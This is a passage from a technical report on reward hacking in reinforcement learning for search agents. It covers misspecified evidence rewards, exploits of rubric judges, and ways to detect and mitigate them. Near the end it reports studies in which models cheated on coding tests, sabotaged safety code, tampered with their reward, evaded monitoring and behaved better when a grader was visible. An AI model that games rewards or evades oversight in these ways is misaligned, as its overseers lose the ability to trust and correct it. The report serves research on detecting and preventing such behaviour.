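The two rewards rank the first three policies in the same order. The random mixture in the last row does better at the task than the one-search policy but earns less shaped reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

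This is little cause for concern, because making two searches is best under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues note that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward may never be hacked.

The test is easier to pass when the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from. In one of their examples, a robot can clean three rooms that matter equally. A reward for cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, but a reward for only one is hackable because the robot earns more for cleaning that room than for cleaning both of the others. Similarly, if an answer needs three equally valuable facts, a designer could safely leave one, but not two, out of the evidence reward, as long as the agent doesn't choose at random.

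Skalse and colleagues also claimed that, for any reward and any finite set of policies with at least two different behaviours, there is a second reward that is unhackable relative to the first, ranks the policies differently and doesn't score them all the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this. With only two policies, for instance, a second reward can only agree with the first, reverse its ranking or score both policies the same, and none of these meets all the conditions.

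### What is wrong with the evidence reward?

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) classifies faulty rewards by what the designer got wrong. Each type of fault has a counterpart in evidence rewards.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example in an evidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The reward has the right ingredients in the wrong proportions | A confirming document earns 0.5, although it barely raises accuracy |
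| Ontological | The reward uses a different quantity to represent the goal | Passages that contain the word "Lyon" count as evidence about the birthplace |
| Scope | The reward measures the right thing in too few places | A judge reads only the excerpts that the agent submits, so contradicting pages don't count |

Adjusting a coefficient can fix misweighting, the wrongly weighted trade-off described in the first section. The other two faults let the agent earn reward for behaviour that only looks like useful information-gathering, so the designer has to change what the reward measures.

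Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards for simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and for an Atari game, and trained larger and larger models on each. As the models grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. These were one of the four misweighted rewards, three of the four ontological ones, and the only one with a scope fault. That fits the idea that misweighting is the milder fault, but nine cases are too few to establish it. In the Atari game, a misweighted reward that had seemed harmless also reduced the true reward when training ran for longer.

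In one traffic simulation, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small models merged their car onto a motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger models stopped the car on the slip road. Average speed rose because the motorway traffic no longer had to slow down, but the stopped car never completed its journey.

### A good sign until it becomes a target

Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic when people drive normally. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, built this into their definition. They start from a *base policy*, which represents ordinary behaviour. A reward $\tilde{R}$ counts as a reasonable proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two are positively correlated over the situations and actions that the base policy produces:

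$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R}-\tilde{m}}{\tilde{\sigma}}\cdot\frac{R-m}{\sigma}\right] = r > 0$$

Here $m$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy, and $\tilde{m}$ and $\tilde{\sigma}$ are the corresponding values for the proxy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

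This fits evidence counts well. Suppose an untrained search agent makes 100 attempts at similar questions, and treat each attempt as a single action. In a few attempts, the agent puts every possible answer in its query. This always brings up a page that meets the scoring rule, but the page never helps the agent.

| Behaviour | Attempts | Relevant document found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
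| Ordinary search, successful | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| Packed query | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ordinary search, unsuccessful | 50 | 0 | 10 |

Finding a document has a correlation of 0.6 with answering correctly. The agent is right 80% of the time when it finds one and 20% when it doesn't. But if the designer rewards only finding documents, the agent gets the reward every time it uses a packed query and less than half the time it uses an ordinary search. An agent that learns to pack every query always finds a document, but its accuracy falls from 50% to zero.

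Keeping the task reward gives some protection. If a correct answer also earns 1, packing the query is the better policy only when the evidence reward is above 1. But on questions the agent never answers correctly, any evidence reward favours packing, and those are the questions where it has the most influence in GRPO.

The comparison with a base policy can miss waste. An agent whose accuracy rises from 50% to 55% while it makes eight useless searches per question isn't hacking by this definition, unless the true reward penalises those searches. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes a similar comparison, applying the definition from Skalse and colleagues to just two policies, the optimised one and a reference policy.

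Pan and colleagues found that a positive correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward does not prevent agents from exploiting the proxy. In most cases, the rewards their agents exploited were strongly correlated with the true reward, both early in training and at the end.

### Keeping one measurement out of training

A designer can check for reward hacking by setting aside some questions and a measure of success that training never uses. For a search agent, the measure could be accuracy minus the true cost of its searches. The designer periodically pauses training and runs the agent on these questions. If the shaped reward keeps rising while the held-out measure falls, the agent may be hacking the reward.

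Recording the evidence reward separately from the task reward lets the designer see which one raised the total. A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 could come from ten more correct answers per hundred questions, or from one extra document per question with no more correct answers. If the designer uses the held-out questions to choose a coefficient or decide when to stop training, the final evaluation needs fresh questions, because the chosen version may have done well on the first set by luck.

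Success is harder to measure when there is no reference answer. Designers then often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good response. A language model judges which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of those criteria. Three studies from 2026 measured how models exploit such rewards.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model with GRPO to answer medical and science questions. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap but makes many mistakes, and in others it was the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies, not used in training, checked the responses.

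Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of new credits that are mistakes can rise even if the model isn't learning to exploit its judge. Once a model stops improving, there are few real gains left to credit, so the judge's random mistakes make up more of the new credits. But a separate medical benchmark suggests that the model did get worse. When trained with the weak judge, its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with the strong judge it was still improving when training ended.

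The training judges mostly went wrong by accepting responses that met only part of a criterion, crediting responses with something they never stated, or accepting responses that were merely on roughly the right topic. Both judges made these mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

A better judge didn't fix the rubric. Even in a run with a strong training judge, strong judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. Training had made responses more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. In Pan and colleagues' terms, the rubric had a scope fault.

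Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. The model writes responses while it can see the rubric, and software calculates how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a designer could use it to decide roughly when to stop training.

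**Planting a known flaw.** Real judges have many flaws, so it is hard to tell when a model starts exploiting one of them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted flaws of their own. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing or praise for itself. They used the score without this bonus to measure quality.

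The start of hacking was defined as the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the planted feature both exceeded their thresholds. Because the thresholds are arbitrary, the final estimate was the most common starting step across 12 pairs of thresholds.

A 4B model began hacking in six of eight runs, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. It started sooner when the feature it exploited had been more common in good responses than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. In the instruction-following runs, hacking began at step 116 for the feature most associated with success and at step 478 for the one least associated with it. The three medical runs followed the same pattern. Six runs are few, but a designer can easily make the same check by looking for low-effort habits that happen to accompany success early in training, such as the reasoning blocks, described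 earlier, that multiplied before one search agent collapsed.

Some of this hacking would not count under the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires a model to end up worse than it started. On the medical benchmark, the original model scored 42.8 and a model trained without a planted flaw scored 47.4. The model trained with a bonus for self-praise fell to 36.1, but the one trained with a bonus for blessings scored 43.2, so it lost most of the benefit of training without falling below the original model.

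Wang and colleagues also built an agent to detect the start of hacking from training logs. The logs contain the responses and their scores but not the separate quality score, so the agent has the same information a real designer would have.

**Changing the criteria at every step** *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and checked progress every 20 steps with a stronger model that cost 20 times as much. An 8B model trained on medical questions at first improved according to both judges. At around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

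Yang and colleagues treated it as the sign of hacking when one judge's score rose while the other's fell. The size of the gap between the scores means little, because one judge may simply score more generously, but a constant difference in generosity can't make the scores move in opposite directions.

The remedy removes a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns a reward every time. All responses to the same prompt are still scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can compare them. The table shows the 8B model's results without dropout and with about 50% dropout.

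| Training | Stronger judge's best score | Stronger judge's average, steps 400–600 | Gap between judges, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, no dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medical, with dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science, no dropout | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science, with dropout | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the hacking without preventing it. On the science questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping training at the peak would have helped far more, since the model without dropout peaked about 10 points above the dropout model's later average. A designer who can occasionally check the model with a stronger judge should probably start with early stopping.

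### Do these results apply to search agents?

All three studies trained models to write responses rather than to search. Their results should carry over best when a language model judges a search agent's evidence or final report. For example, a judge that treats a partly met criterion as fully met might accept evidence that names a film but not its director.

When a question has a reference answer, the designer can measure accuracy easily, without a panel. But a fall in accuracy alone doesn't establish hacking. The *ReZero* agent's accuracy, for example, fell to zero both with and without its bonus for repeated searches. Hacking would be a likelier explanation if the agent earned more of the bonus as its accuracy fell, whereas if both fell, training had probably broken down more generally.

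Rubric Dropout is less applicable to most search agents, because a typical evidence reward has only one criterion. It could be tried with *InfoFlow*, which rewards several sub-goals, by leaving out some of them at each step. This might discourage an agent from always identifying the same easy kind of name, but it wouldn't discourage listing every plausible name, because that satisfies whichever sub-goals remain.

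### Changing one coefficient at a time

A designer can also train several agents that differ only in the size of the evidence reward. If the agents search gradually more as the reward increases, the reward is probably weighted wrongly against their other objectives. If behaviour changes suddenly at a certain reward size, the agents may have switched to a different strategy, and the designer should read rollouts from either side of that point.

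The number of searches can jump even when none of them are counterfeit. In the earlier ten-search example, raising the bonus per search from 0.03 to 0.05 took the agent from four searches to ten only because the bonus then exceeded the cost.

GRPO can also produce a misleading jump in behaviour between no bonus and the smallest one, with little change after that. This can happen because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can give a bonus of 0.001 the same effect as one of 0.1. Removing the division before the test avoids this.

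The best evidence of sudden changes comes from Pan and colleagues, who found them in four of their nine cases, including the car on the slip road. But they varied the size of the model rather than a coefficient in the reward. The test is therefore probably worth repeating whenever the model changes, since a coefficient that was safe for a small model may not be safe for a larger one.

Results from the search agents in earlier sections add little. FactAgent was most accurate at the middle of three weights on its evidence reward, but three weights are too few to tell a gradual change from a sudden one, and accuracy alone doesn't show what the agent did differently.

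### Removing the shaping late in training

If an evidence reward is only there to help an agent learn, the agent should eventually perform well without it. A designer can test this by removing it partway through training and continuing with the task reward alone. If accuracy rises, the evidence reward was probably hurting performance. If accuracy falls, the agent still depended on it, as in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where scores dropped as the novelty reward faded out.

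An agent may well keep making needless searches in this test, because a correct answer earns the same task reward with or without them. In *SAAS*, the agent still made many such searches after training on accuracy alone, and it cut back only when its designers added a search penalty. So to stop over-searching, a designer may have to remove the bonus and then add a penalty that reflects the resources a search actually uses.

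### Preparing for the worst true reward

The designer may not know exactly how an evidence reward is flawed. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train an agent to do well under the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. They prove that, compared with a reference policy, the agent's true reward changes by at least:

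$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde{R}] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde{R}]^2}$$

Both rewards are measured in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The term $\chi^2$ measures how much the agent's mix of situations and actions differs from the reference policy's. Training maximises the whole expression, which rises with the proxy reward and falls as this difference grows.

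In the example with 100 attempts, $r$ is 0.6. Suppose the agent learns to find a document every time, using the same mix of ordinary and packed queries as in its earlier successful attempts. Then $\chi^2$ is 1 and the expression comes to 0.6 standard deviations, which guarantees a rise in accuracy from 50% to 80%.

If the agent packs every query instead, it earns the same evidence reward. But it used to do this in only 5% of attempts, so $\chi^2$ is 19 and the expression is about −2.8. The guarantee no longer rules out any loss of accuracy, and the method steers training away from this policy without anyone having to identify the trick.

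Laidlaw and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler penalty based on the same $\chi^2$ divergence. Most language model training instead penalises changes in the probability of each word. The newer penalties depend on what those words lead to, which matters for search because changing one word in a query can return entirely different pages.

Liu and colleagues tested their method in five settings, including traffic, glucose control and language model training, but not search. Compared with the penalty from Laidlaw and colleagues, it had better worst-case results and similar results on the true reward. The better worst-case results are less impressive because the method optimises for the worst case.

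The method would be hard to apply to a search agent for two reasons. Nobody has a principled way to choose $r$, and Liu and colleagues chose values ranging from 0.3 to 0.9. The guarantee also covers only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes produces. Designers usually add an evidence reward because the agent hasn't yet learned to search well, so the reference policy may produce good searches as rarely as it produces searches that exploit the reward.

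Liu and colleagues also offer a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known quantities, as most shaped rewards are. It shows which weights would be worst for the agent, and so where the reward is easiest to exploit. It loses much of its advantage if the true reward depends on something other than these quantities.

### Does the behaviour outlast the reward?

An agent that learned to run searches just to look thorough might keep doing so in a new setting where gathering evidence isn't rewarded. It might also learn something broader, such as looking for ways to cheat. Anthropic studied the broader possibility in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025.

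In one experiment, researchers taught a language model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments where those cheats worked. One cheat made a program exit early so that its tests appeared to pass. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to passing programming tasks. For example, it sabotaged code meant for safety research and cooperated with people who had harmful aims. Further training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in conversation, but it still sometimes misbehaved when working as an agent.

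The study didn't test evidence rewards, and its setting differs from search in ways that probably matter. The researchers told the model about the cheats and chose environments that were vulnerable to them. The model could also recognise that it was cheating. When the researchers used the training prompt to tell the model that these cheats were acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. A redundant search breaks no rule, so it seems less likely to lead to wider misbehaviour. Inventing a source to satisfy a judge is much closer to the cheating Anthropic studied.

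In a later Anthropic experiment, described in *training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers trained a large model on 80 environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but it behaved well when nothing in the test looked like a grader. If search agents learn in a similar way, designers should test them both with and without signs that someone is scoring their evidence.

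Reading the agent's reasoning may also help detect proxy behaviour. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), an overview from an AI risk research institute, cites a finding that the model's reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of reward hacking episodes. The rationale often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, so a reader looking for an admission of cheating could miss the exploit.

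The closest evidence for search agents is the earlier finding that, on medical questions, Search-R1 made more unsupported or uncited claims than its starting model. Its training included no evidence reward, but the result suggests that an agent's poor habits with evidence can carry over to a subject it never trained on.
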